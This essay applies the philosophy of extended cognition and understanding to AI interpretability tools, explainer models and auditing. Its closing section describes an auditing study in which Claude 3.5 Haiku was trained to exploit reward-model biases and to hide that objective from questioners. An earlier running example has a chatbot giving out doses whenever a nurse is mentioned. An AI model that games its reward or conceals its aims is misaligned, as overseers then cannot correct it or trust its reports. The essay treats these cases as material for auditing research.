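This idea comes from the theory of extended cognition, which holds that a person's thinking can literally include things outside the body. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, illustrate it with Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work would seem to be part of the player's thinking, and they see no relevant difference between the implant and the button. They conclude that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking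 outside it.

They then make a similar argument about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto also had the belief before he looked up the address. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief, even with exactly the same brain.

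People don't believe everything they could look up, however. Clark and Chalmers identify three features that make Otto's notebook special:

1. It is reliably available, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can easily get the information when he needs it.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.

They also mention a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed each entry in the past and wrote it down for that reason. They hesitate to require this, because people may acquire some beliefs without being conscious of doing so. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these criteria, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. According to Record and Miller's *Taking iPhone Seriously*, Chalmers has since come to think his iPhone extends his mind, and Clark agrees.

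Even if Otto's notebook gives him beliefs, it doesn't follow that a notebook could give him understanding. Daniel, who repeats the labels in a pipeline's report but cannot use them, would not understand the network any better if he carried the report everywhere. To show that understanding can extend into tools, a philosopher needs a case in which the tool helps someone see how the facts fit together.

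### An engineer with pen and paper

Toon offers such a case. Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, is watching planes with Tom, who asks why they experience Dutch roll, a motion in turbulence in which a plane's nose swings from side to side while its wings rock. The equations fill a page of lecture notes for a graduate course. Barbara remembers the principles and the relevant facts about the plane, but she can't connect them in her head. She writes down some simplified equations, sketches a tilted plane with arrows to show how it will move, and then sketches its position a moment later. This lets her see how a crosswind turns the nose to the left, which gives the right wing more lift and rolls the plane to the left. Without pen and paper, she might not even be able to say how a change in one variable would affect the others.

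The argument that Barbara's understanding extends onto the paper has four premises:

1. To understand Dutch roll, a person must grasp how the principles and the facts fit together, as well as knowing them.
2. Barbara understands Dutch roll.
3. She can connect the principles and the facts only by writing and drawing.
4. The writing and drawing are part of her grasp of the connections, and do more than report it or set it off.

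If all four premises are true, Barbara's understanding takes place partly on paper. Most recent philosophers of understanding accept the first. The third is a stipulation about an imaginary engineer, and Toon acknowledges that only empirical work could show how many real scientists are like her. Critics object more to the second and fourth.

### Whether Barbara understands

Toon rejects the objection that anyone who needs to scribble on paper doesn't really understand Dutch roll, comparing it to saying that people who need paper to multiply 567 by 843 can't do arithmetic. They can't do the multiplication in their heads, but nobody thinks arithmetic requires that. If understanding had to work without aids, scientists would understand far less of the world than we suppose.

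Barbara can cope when the situation changes, which answers a critic who might say she is only following a procedure by rote. If Tom asks what would happen if the wings were swept back, as on a military jet, she can redraw the sketch and work out the answer, whereas someone following instructions blindly would be lost. A student could also memorise a procedure, carry it out without props, and understand nothing. Whether someone relies on tools is therefore a separate question from whether they are following a procedure by rote, and the four-part test can detect rote performance with or without tools.

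Deciding which tools count is harder. Suppose Tom is at his computer and has the web address of an online aeronautics course. Everything he needs is available to him, and given enough time he might work through the course and grasp how the principles apply. Yet it would be absurd to say that he already understands Dutch roll. Toon replies that extended understanding must meet conditions at least as strict as those for extended belief. Tom can't easily get at the relevant information, because he would have to study other material to follow it, and he is unlikely to endorse it automatically. He would also answer questions slowly and hesitantly, which makes people less willing to credit someone with understanding.

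Toon describes these considerations as rough and ready, and speed in particular seems a poor guide. An interpretability researcher may need a day to answer a what-if question and still understand the network better than a colleague who answers at once. A better reason to distinguish Tom from Barbara is that she can already explain Dutch roll using paper, while he would first have to learn how. After he had taken the course, he might need the website as Barbara needs her paper, and the two cases would then be much closer.

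Barbara's paper is also blank when she picks it up, so the aeronautics on it comes from her. Toon is inclined to say that she could sometimes still understand even if she needed a prompt card for the equations. But the more of the explanation a tool supplies, the more we need to know what its user can do with it. This matters for interpretability because a database of labels or an attribution graph is already filled in when the user gets it.

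### Whether the paper is part of her understanding

By stipulation, Barbara can't reach the answer without paper, so she isn't drawing only to communicate with Tom, which would have made the fourth premise false. A subtler objection is that the paper is a trigger. On this view, Barbara has a disposition to grasp Dutch roll and needs paper to exercise it, just as she needs oxygen. Once she has finished drawing, the grasp is in her head and she can throw the paper away.

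Toon asks why we should assume that everything on the paper eventually gets copied into her head. We could test this for a particular person. If Tom hid the sketches and asked about swept-back wings, only an engineer who had absorbed the explanation could answer without drawing again. The results would probably vary, because some people stop needing a diagram after using it often enough.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that people rely heavily on tools but denies that this makes the tools part of their thinking, a position known as embedded cognition. For example, a historian explaining why Germany invaded Poland needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, psychologists may have to study Barbara's paper to explain how she thinks, without the paper being part of her thinking.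 Rupert adds that if embedded and extended cognition explain the evidence equally well, we should prefer embedded cognition, the more conservative theory, which leaves cognition inside the organism.

Toon favours extended cognition but doesn't claim to have refuted Rupert. On Rupert's view, Barbara's understanding would be a hybrid, with a cognitive part in her head and a non-cognitive part on the paper, so it still wouldn't be entirely in her head. Rupert could reply that the understanding is in her head and the paper only helps her use it. But that doesn't fit well with the fact that she can't connect the principles and the facts without the paper.

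Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, put a related objection as a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they trace the theory of extended cognition to two errors. In their view, its supporters mistake interacting with a thinking system for being part of one, and pay too little attention to what makes a process cognitive.

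The joke is weaker against Toon than it may seem, because nobody has to say that the paper understands Dutch roll. A single neuron in Barbara's brain doesn't understand it either, yet neurons are part of what does. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that Adams and Aizawa's criticisms fail to undermine the case for the extended mind. But Adams and Aizawa are right that interaction alone isn't enough. A researcher interacts with a keyboard all day, and nobody would count it as part of the researcher's understanding of a network. A supporter of extended understanding has to explain why a graph is different.

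One explanation is that the graph changes which questions the researcher can answer, while a different keyboard would not. That makes sense if understanding consists of abilities, and Toon notes that there is then little point in asking whether it is inside or outside the head. We can ask instead which combination of person and tools passes the four-part test. Rupert could accept the answer too, as long as nobody took it to show where the thinking happens. On either view, "Ruth understands the circuit" and "Ruth understands the circuit when she has the graph" are different claims, and perhaps only the second is true.

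### The model and its user

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski apply this approach to scientific models. Their example is Thomas Schelling's explanation of why cities are often ethnically segregated. Schelling represented a city as a checkerboard with two kinds of residents and some empty squares. Residents who are unhappy with the mix of their neighbours move to a random empty square. If everyone wanted to be in the majority, segregation would be easy to predict. Surprisingly, the board also becomes highly segregated if residents only want to avoid being a small minority, such as less than a third of their neighbourhood.

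Working this out by thought alone would be nearly impossible, because each move changes other residents' neighbourhoods and may make them want to move too. A board or a computer keeps track of the consequences. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski therefore conclude that the model and the modeller together are the subject that understands. Harris reaches a similar conclusion about extended mental states in general, arguing that a mind can extend into objects although the self does not. The individual who uses the object would then not be the subject of the extended state. Toon, by contrast, attributes the understanding to Barbara, although the paper is part of what makes it possible.

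Kuorikoski and Ylikoski distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand the world, as Malfatti does with theories. Someone may know how the checkerboard will respond to any change in its rules and still make poor predictions about Chicago, because the board leaves out income, discrimination and the practices of estate agents. Skill with the model can create an illusion of understanding the city. The danger is greater with ready-made software, because its users may not know all its assumptions, how changing a part would affect it, or where it stops being reliable.

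Attribution graphs carry the same risk, because they describe a replacement model and not the network. A researcher could become very good at predicting how activity flows through the graph without getting better at predicting what the network does.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest measuring what a tool adds by comparing how many what-if questions people answer correctly with and without it. Suppose Ruth answers 20 new questions about a larger circuit, and experiments on the network determine the right answers. If she gets 7 right on her own and 16 with the graph, the graph adds 9 correct answers. We could also ask her beforehand how many she expects to get right. If she expects 8 without the graph and 19 with it, her overestimate grows from 1 to 3. The graph has then greatly improved her understanding but also made her somewhat more overconfident.

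If the answers came from the graph instead of the network, Ruth could score 20 out of 20 by reading the graph correctly, even if the graph were wrong about the network.

### When a tool becomes too easy to trust

Otto doesn't test his notebook each time he opens it, and this automatic endorsement is one reason to count the notebook as part of his mind. But a person who automatically endorses machine-written labels will accept many false ones. Clark (2015) discusses a general form of this problem in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*.

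Many philosophers think that knowledge must be due to a person's own abilities. Clark discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of Temp, who reads a room's temperature from a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match it. Temp's beliefs are always true, but this has almost nothing to do with his skill, so he doesn't seem to know the temperature. It might help if Temp learned when the thermometer was reliable. By the same reasoning, Otto should pay attention to whether his notebook is reliable.

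This creates a dilemma in which, as Clark puts it, we can apparently have "knowing Otto or extended Otto, but not both". People don't normally inspect their memories as if they were instruments, so if Otto consciously checks the notebook, it looks more like equipment than a part of him. If he doesn't check it, it is hard to see why his true beliefs should count as knowledge.

Clark proposes that people can check their sources without being aware of it. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and learns how much weight to give each source in a given situation. People rely less on their eyes in fog, for example. If Temp's helper took every Wednesday off, Temp's brain could gradually learn to disregard the thermometer on Wednesdays, even if Temp never noticed. Otto's brain could unconsciously check his notebook in the same way it checks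 memory, so he could use the notebook fluently and still be sensitive to its errors.

This works only if errors have consequences that a person's brain can learn from. If Otto goes to the wrong street, he won't find the museum, but a researcher who believes a false label may see no sign that anything is wrong. Ruth discovered the mistake in the nurse label only because a patient happened to mention a nurse. For most features in a database, nobody ever makes a prediction that could fail. Researchers therefore can't rely on learning unconsciously which labels to distrust, and need to check the labels deliberately.

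Clark mentions that some airport scanners occasionally show the operator a false image of a suspicious object, which keeps the operator alert and lets supervisors measure that alertness. A laboratory could similarly add some wrong labels to its database, keep a secret list of them, and record how often researchers noticed them. A researcher who caught most of them would have shown some ability to correct errors, which is one part of the four-part test. If researchers caught hardly any, that would suggest they were endorsing labels as automatically as Otto endorses his notebook.

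A researcher can also trust some parts of a tool more than others. Ruth may reasonably accept without question that a feature's activation was 0.8, if the recording software has a long history of getting such numbers right. She should be more careful about the label that an explainer model gave the feature. Clark ends by asking how people can design and use new tools with proper caution while still being able to use them fluently. For labels, separating the measurement from its interpretation would help with both.

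### Facilitated, extended and distributed knowledge

Pritchard has since proposed a scale that helps to describe how closely a person and a resource work together. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, distinguishes three grades of knowledge in scientific collaboration:

- Knowledge is *socially facilitated* when a scientist relies on others but uses her own judgement in doing so. She might accept a colleague's calibration reading because she knows the colleague's record and would notice an obvious mistake.
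- It is *socially extended* when two people have worked together so closely, with so much feedback between them, that the colleague's work has become part of her own thinking. The resulting knowledge is still hers.
- It is *distributed* when it belongs to the group and can't be reduced to what the members know.

The first two grades have technological counterparts. An astronomer who uses the Hubble telescope to map deep space at first relies on it as a separate instrument, and has to know how to point it and interpret its data. Her knowledge is then technologically facilitated. With long practice, she may come to use the telescope as fluently as her eyes and talk of "seeing" distant objects through it. Her knowledge would then be technologically extended.

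Pritchard doesn't deny that distributed knowledge exists, but thinks its supporters have to show why a weaker grade isn't enough. For example, each member of a large particle physics team may have knowledge that depends heavily on colleagues, which requires no group mind, even if the knowledge seems to belong to the whole team. Likewise, a person could know more by working with an AI system without the two forming a new thinker.

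K. Brad Wray has objected that when one member of a team fabricates data, people blame that member and not the others, which suggests that their thinking was separate. Mark Sprevak raised a version of this objection in the exchange that followed *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*. If an assistant's work is literally part of the lead scientist's thinking, then an error in that work is also an error in the lead scientist's thinking, and it would be odd if the lead scientist always escaped blame. Pritchard replied that people are not to blame for faults they couldn't reasonably have detected, such as a memory error caused by an undiagnosed brain lesion. Sprevak thought that science sets a higher standard. When a bug in Excel or a faulty Intel chip spoils published results, the scientists are still responsible, because they should have checked the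 results in other ways.

A researcher who counts an interpretability tool as part of their understanding, and takes credit for what it makes possible, also has a reason to take responsibility for its mistakes. If Ruth claims to understand a circuit with the help of a database, she can't dismiss a false label in it as somebody else's problem.

### Grading four interpretability tools

These criteria give different results for four kinds of tool that interpretability researchers use. The grades in the table assume a competent user, and any particular tool might do better or worse.

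| Tool | Available and easy to use? | Should users endorse it automatically? | New what-if questions it helps to answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention run by the researcher | Yes, with the network's weights and suitable software | The measurements, but not every interpretation | Any that the researcher can turn into an experiment | Facilitated, or extended with long practice |
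| Browsable database of labels | Yes | No | Few | Facilitated |
| Interactive circuit graph | Yes, once a program has traced the prompt | No, because the graph is inexact | Many, mainly about that prompt | Facilitated, or extended with long practice |
| Agent that returns a finished report | Yes, but new questions may need a new run | No | Those whose answers the reader can infer from the report | Facilitated |

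When Ruth changes a feature to see what the chatbot does, she is like a Tetris player who presses the button to find out whether a shape fits. With good software, she could test and revise an idea many times in an hour. The experiments could then become part of how she thinks about the circuit, as the telescope became part of how the astronomer sees.

But interventions also show why a person with a tool can answer questions without understanding anything: running the experiment on the network produces the answer. If that were enough for understanding, anybody with the weights and some code would understand every circuit in the network. Somebody who can only run the experiment that a question describes can't explain the result, notice that a label is wrong, or say which other behaviour might be affected. Ruth could do these things because she had an idea of how the circuit worked and chose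 sentences that would test it. A fair comparison of people with and without this tool would therefore let them run some experiments, but not the one that directly answers the question.

A database of labels comes closest to Otto's notebook. A researcher can keep it open all day, find a feature in seconds, and easily come to believe its contents by habit. It fails only the disputed fourth condition, because Otto chose his entries and no researcher has consciously endorsed a million labels. But it gives the researcher little of what Barbara gets from her paper. The researcher can read that one feature responds to nurses and another to questions about doses, but the labels alone don't show how the two interact. So a tool can meet most of the conditions for extended belief while adding little to understanding.

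For the same reason, users' automatic endorsement of a database should not raise its grade. A user who consults the scores, reads some of the passages behind each label and looks for exceptions has facilitated knowledge when the labels are true. A user who believes everything in the database may meet more of the conditions for an extended mind, but will be worse at finding errors.

An interactive circuit graph is more like Barbara's sketches. The user can follow a connection, merge several features into one node, or ask what would remain without a given node. Deciding which features to merge, as Anthropic's researchers did in the acronym example, requires some grasp of the mechanism. With enough practice, a researcher might reason with such graphs as fluently as Barbara reasons with arrows.

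Unlike Barbara's paper, the graph already contains a proposed explanation. It also covers a single prompt and holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't show how attention would change in a new case. Its users need to know these limits to judge which what-if inferences to trust. Someone who had run the intervention that gave 91 in Anthropic's addition example would know where to be careful, while someone who had only explored the graph would probably have predicted 92 with confidence. A researcher who combines the graph with interventions therefore has the strongest claim to extended understanding among the users of these four tools.

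An agent that returns a finished report has already chosen the hypotheses, run the experiments and drawn the conclusions, so its user has much less to do. The user relies on the agent as Pritchard's scientist relies on the colleague who reports a calibration reading. The user can gain knowledge by considering the agent's record and watching for obvious mistakes, but the agent's investigation doesn't become part of the user's thinking just because its results are useful.

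That could change if the user took part in the investigation. Suppose Ruth sees the agent's hypotheses as it forms them, suggests testing a sentence about a patient's nurse, looks at the result and asks for another test. If they worked like this for months, correcting each other, she might come to rely on the agent as fluently as she does on a graph. Her knowledge would then be technologically extended if the agent is only a tool, or socially extended if the agent can itself understand the circuit.

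## Whether the explaining model understands, or nobody does

If Ruth works with an interpretability agent for months, the agent may also come to understand the circuits they study. It forms hypotheses, designs experiments, revises its conclusions and answers questions about them. People would take this as evidence of understanding in a human colleague. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), whether a machine understands depends on the account of understanding. A machine that performs well enough can qualify under an account based on abilities but fail to under one that requires suitable internal representations.

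On the ability account, an agent, like Ruth, understands a circuit to the extent that it passes the four-part test. Existing agents have passed parts of it. InterpAgent corrected the label on the informal-French feature, and Haklay and colleagues' agent tried its explanations on new kinds of sentences. But these results come from different systems and cover only one or two abilities each, so they don't show that any single agent understands a circuit as well as Ruth understands hers.

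### Looking for understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look at the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding that a language model can develop:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
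- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects facts about a situation and keeps them up to date. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. Simple classifiers could still read the state of all 64 squares from its activations almost perfectly. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model chose moves that suited the altered board.
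- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them.

Nanda and colleagues found a striking example of principled understanding in a small network that they trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right too. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation and to add the rotations, so a total above 113 simply goes round the circle again. For numbers $a$ and $b$, each possible answer $c$ gets a score of roughly

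$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where each $k$ stands for a circle that turns at a different speed.

One circle would be too imprecise. With $k = 1$, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. With $k = 20$, the score for 14 falls to 0.44, but 30 now scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both circles gives 13 a total of 2, compared with 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30. The network uses five circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

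Beckmann and Queloz credit this network with principled understanding because it no longer depends on sums it has seen before. However, it only partly passes the four-part test. It can solve new sums, but it can't explain addition, notice a mistake or apply the method to the hours on a clock, so it understands a single operation at most.

Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding crystallised, because training has fixed it in the weights. Fluid understanding is the ability to work out a new principle on the spot, and an interpretability agent needs a lot of it. The agent's weights don't change while it studies a circuit, so it has to work out the mechanism from experimental results it has just received. Beckmann and Queloz thought language models were generally worse at this than people. The mathematics that OpenAI's model produced in 2026 suggests that the gap has narrowed a lot, though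 proving a theorem is a different task from explaining a network.

### Reciting an explanation

People have long treated a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, according to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026). This works fairly well with human experts, who can seldom fluently explain a mechanism they don't understand. But a language model may be able to give a fluent explanation because it was in the training data. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, could recite the published account of the indirect object circuit without running any experiments.

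The recitation listed one attention head both as a head that detects repeated names and as one that attends to the previous word. Someone who understood the circuit could say whether the head does both jobs, or at least suggest an experiment to find out.

Someone who learns an explanation from a paper can still understand it. Ruth may have learned about Name Mover Heads by reading about them too, but she can do more with the explanation than repeat it. Haklay and colleagues were surprised that their systems reproduced the published findings imperfectly even though Claude had those findings in memory. This suggests that storing an explanation and applying it to particular heads are different abilities.

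Researchers could better distinguish recitation from understanding by relabelling the network. The heads in one layer of a transformer add their outputs together, so renumbering them doesn't change the network's behaviour. Suppose a researcher swaps the numbers of a Name Mover Head and an unimportant head in the same layer. An agent that recites the paper will describe the wrong head, while an agent that relies on its experiments will find the right one under its new number. An agent might still recall the list of roles from the paper and use its experiments only to match heads to them, so the researcher should also ask what-if questions that the paper doesn't answer.

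Researchers with access to the explainer's weights could also test it by removing the parts that matter only for a few inputs. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues did this to a model. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions about a text it had been given. An explainer that could still explain a circuit after this removal would probably be working from the evidence.

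### Consciousness and responsibility

Some philosophers would deny that abilities are enough for understanding. If grasping a circuit means consciously experiencing how its parts fit together, an agent without experiences does not understand it, however well it does on the test. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have and current models lack.

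But Ruth still understands the circuit while she is asleep, so understanding can't just be an experience. A defender of conscious grasp could reply that she would have the experience if she woke up and thought about the circuit. But nobody else could check whether she had it, as Delarivière argued about Euclid. An agent's users can ask it the same questions and test the same answers whether or not it has experiences.

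Another objection is that a model can't answer for what it says. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a language model can communicate competently without being a knower, and that meaning, interpretation and responsibility remain with people. Yet someone could post an excellent explanation of a circuit anonymously and never answer for it. Readers would have less reason to trust the post, but they wouldn't conclude that its writer didn't understand the circuit. Responsibility seems to matter more for whether we should rely on an explainer than for whether the explainer understands.

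### A model on the team

Suppose Jakob leaves, and Anna and Helen replace him with an agent. The agent can run the patching experiments he ran, so the team can still answer the manager's question about Portuguese. Judged by what it can do, the team understands the circuit as well as it did with Jakob.

Boyd's account also requires members to recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal they couldn't reach alone. An agent can act as if it recognised this, for example by asking Anna for a number it lacks or telling Helen that a result contradicts her draft. Whether that is enough depends on the same dispute about abilities and experience.

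*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) draws on Pinell, who argues that language models lack a grounding in shared practices and don't participate in a community of interpreters. This description fits a model that labels features in isolation, but it is less apt for an agent that has spent a year following Anna and Helen's conventions and disputing their conclusions.

It is also unclear what the new member would be. The model's weights contain nothing about a newly discovered circuit. During a run, the agent learns about the circuit from experiments, but the run ends once it delivers its report. The log remains, but it can't answer questions. The best candidate is probably the model together with a log that it reads at the start of each run, much as Otto relies on his notebook.

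### Why human understanding might still matter

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, focus more on whose understanding science is for than on whether models understand. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. In their view, people should use the answers, but nobody could say why a vaccine from the oracle works, or carry on without the oracle. They argue that lasting understanding shared by a human community is an indispensable aim of science, even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers.

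Heidari and Mohseni, like Boyd, allow a group's understanding to be spread over members who depend on one another, so no individual has to understand everything. But they require those members to be human, and the community to be able to check and contest what it accepts. People must be able to explain a claim and its limits, reject it if necessary, and keep the skills to continue without a particular AI system. Anna and Helen's new team may not meet the last requirement, because if neither of them can patch a feature, they won't be able to answer the next question when the agent is unavailable.

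Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientists have always depended on experts, but in those cases someone in the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person. When researchers stopped doing statistical calculations by hand, specialists and toolmakers still understood the methods. AI, by contrast, can take over a task without any human keeping the understanding that the task used to require.

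None of this shows that models can't understand. Heidari and Mohseni say it would be hard to deny membership of the scientific community to future systems that could answer for their claims as scientists do. They argue only that a model's understanding wouldn't let people govern their own world unless people came to share that understanding. Human understanding also matters for a practical reason, even to a reader who just wants correct explanations. People can't confirm that an AI system will stay accurate in new areas, or pursue their goals, by relying wholly on that system. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would matter less if researchers had verifiably solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

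Heidari and Mohseni also propose separating verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified if it has passed the checks that its field accepts, and understood if people can also explain, defend and contest it. Authors would state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and whether their own arguments depend on results that nobody understands. People could still use findings that are verified but not yet understood, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works. Most machine-written labels would not count as understood. Many have only a score from another model, so it is doubtful whether they count as verified either.

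Heidari discloses that the wording of the paper's definition of understanding, and of its test for delegating work to AI, came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes. Under the paper's own standard, she needs to be able to defend that wording without Claude.

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) base their advice to engineers on a similar commitment. They point out that a model may have a sophisticated representation of a subject without any person understanding that subject. They treat whether the model itself understands as a separate question.

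Zhu and colleagues also distinguish a lack of evidence from a lack of grasp. If the evidence doesn't support a label, somebody has to investigate further, and better teaching won't help. Readers who can't use a well-supported label need explanation and practice. Daniel had both problems, because the nurse label was wrong and he couldn't have used the formula even if every label had been right.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a team taking over work be tested on whether it can find and combine the relevant expertise, apply it, and say what remains unresolved, because receiving the documents isn't enough. Anna and Helen could give an agent a similar test before it takes over Jakob's work, and again whenever a new model replaces the old one. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their proposals with two hypothetical cases, so they have no measurements of how much people would come to understand.

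### Correct explanations that no one grasps

A pipeline might explain a network correctly without any person or model understanding it. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) asked how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, a more general form of this problem that he called the "anthropocentric predicament". He thought science would for some time remain a hybrid of human and machine work, in which people still have to deal with the results. In a fully automated science, human abilities would no longer matter.

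Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its results. It is *essentially* opaque if, given the person's nature, they could never know all of this. Most simulations are essentially opaque because they are too fast and complex for any human or group to follow. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, but nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

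Anyone with a language model's weights can print every activation, but the list alone is not an explanation. Labels are supposed to provide a higher-level description, but the explainer model produces them through another opaque computation.

Some philosophers see less of a threat to people's place in science. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) presents simulations as amplifying human abilities. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), scientists can still trace what a tool does on their own terms, and evaluate or correct it by the standards of their discipline. Ruth can do this for a circuit of three features. Researchers with a million labels can do it for a sample and for the pipeline's design, but not for each label.

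Suppose agents correctly describe each of the roughly 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token. Each run covers only one neuron, and a program stores the descriptions with a correct account of the connections between neurons. The database then contains a correct explanation, but no person, group or run of the explaining model has understood more than a tiny part of it. Nobody can yet answer a new what-if question about how a hundred of the neurons work together.

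Karl Popper, whom Humphreys mentions as an exception to the human-centred tradition, held that knowledge can exist in books and records independently of any knower. In that sense, the database contains knowledge. But if understanding consists of abilities, a record can't understand anything. A later run of the model might read the whole database and pass the four-part test. Until then, the database makes the understanding available but nobody has it, as with the contents of Dr N's forgotten paper.

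Such a database would not achieve what many interpretability researchers want. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe the field's main aim as scientific understanding, which should give researchers and developers useful, intelligible insights. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Programs might use the database to predict and change the network's behaviour while people still understood very little.

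### An explainer that nobody has explained

The explainer model is also a neural network, and researchers may understand it no better than the network it explains. They could use a second model to explain the explainer, but then they would need a third to explain the second. If people had to understand every explainer before accepting an explanation, they could never accept one.

People can test what an explainer produces without understanding the explainer. Jakob couldn't say how his brain came up with a hypothesis, but Anna could still test it on the chatbot. Explanations can also stop at a suitable level. Williams and colleagues give the example of a neuron firing, which biologists can treat as a single step in one mechanism or explain by the opening and closing of ion channels. The regress is harmless when researchers can test the explainer's output separately, as Ruth did with her dozen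 sentences about nurses.

However, not understanding the explainer makes it harder to know how far the results of such tests extend. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from memorised text and crude shortcuts to circuits that capture a principle. Even if a model succeeds broadly, we can't tell from that which mechanisms it used. Researchers found a circuit in one model that processed the logical form of arguments correctly, but mechanisms that respond to content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises than a valid one about apples and fruit. An explainer might similarly do well on ordinary features, because plausible labels are usually right, but fail on a strange feature that matters for safety.

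The problem is worse if the judge makes the same mistakes as the explainer. Suppose an explainer writes 100 false labels. Let $s$ be the share of these errors that no judge can detect, because explainer and judges have the same blind spot. Each judge independently misses a share $m$ of the other errors. After $n$ judges have checked the labels, the expected number of false labels that remain is

$$100\,\bigl[s + (1-s)\,m^n\bigr].$$

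If each judge misses 20 per cent of the errors it could detect, the results are:

| Number of judges | False labels left if no errors are shared | False labels left if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50.4 |

Three judges catch almost all the false labels if the models share no errors. If the models share half of their errors, the second and third judges hardly help, but their agreement may make people more confident in the labels that remain.

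An explainer and a judge from different companies aren't necessarily independent, since Claude and GPT-5 had apparently both memorised the indirect object paper. If both models have memorised a published account that contains a mistake, the explainer could repeat the mistake and the judge could approve it. Both may also be biased towards neat labels, which could lead them to overlook an exception such as the patient whose nurse was on holiday.

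Researchers therefore need some checks whose errors have a different source. The swap test that Haklay and colleagues proposed is one, because it doesn't need a language model as a judge. People can also write their own test sentences, but they may repeat a model's mistake if they see its label first. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that researchers form their own interpretation before consulting AI, because an AI's reading can anchor theirs. For labels, this means reading the passages that activate a feature before reading the explainer's label. Researchers can also train a known flaw into a network, so that they know part of the right answer before any model looks for it.

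## What audits of deliberately flawed models show

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group planted the flaw, it knows the right answer, which researchers don't have for an ordinary model. The investigators can be people, agents, or people working with agents, so these games come closer than anything else to measuring what people and agents understand together.

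But investigators win an auditing game by finding the flaw, and they rarely have to explain the mechanism behind it. Someone who tried enough messages on the invented chatbot might discover that it gives doses to anyone who mentions a nurse, and could then warn the hospital manager, who might withdraw the chatbot. Ruth, who knows how the circuit works, could also warn that mentioning a nurse might weaken other refusals.

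### A hidden objective and four human teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges, and it may give high scores to things that people don't actually want. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the researchers planted the objective:

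1. They trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that did not exist. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when it answered users.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when people questioned it.

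The finished model had dozens of odd behaviors, all caused by a single objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing tools, reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing this objective, and three of them identified it.

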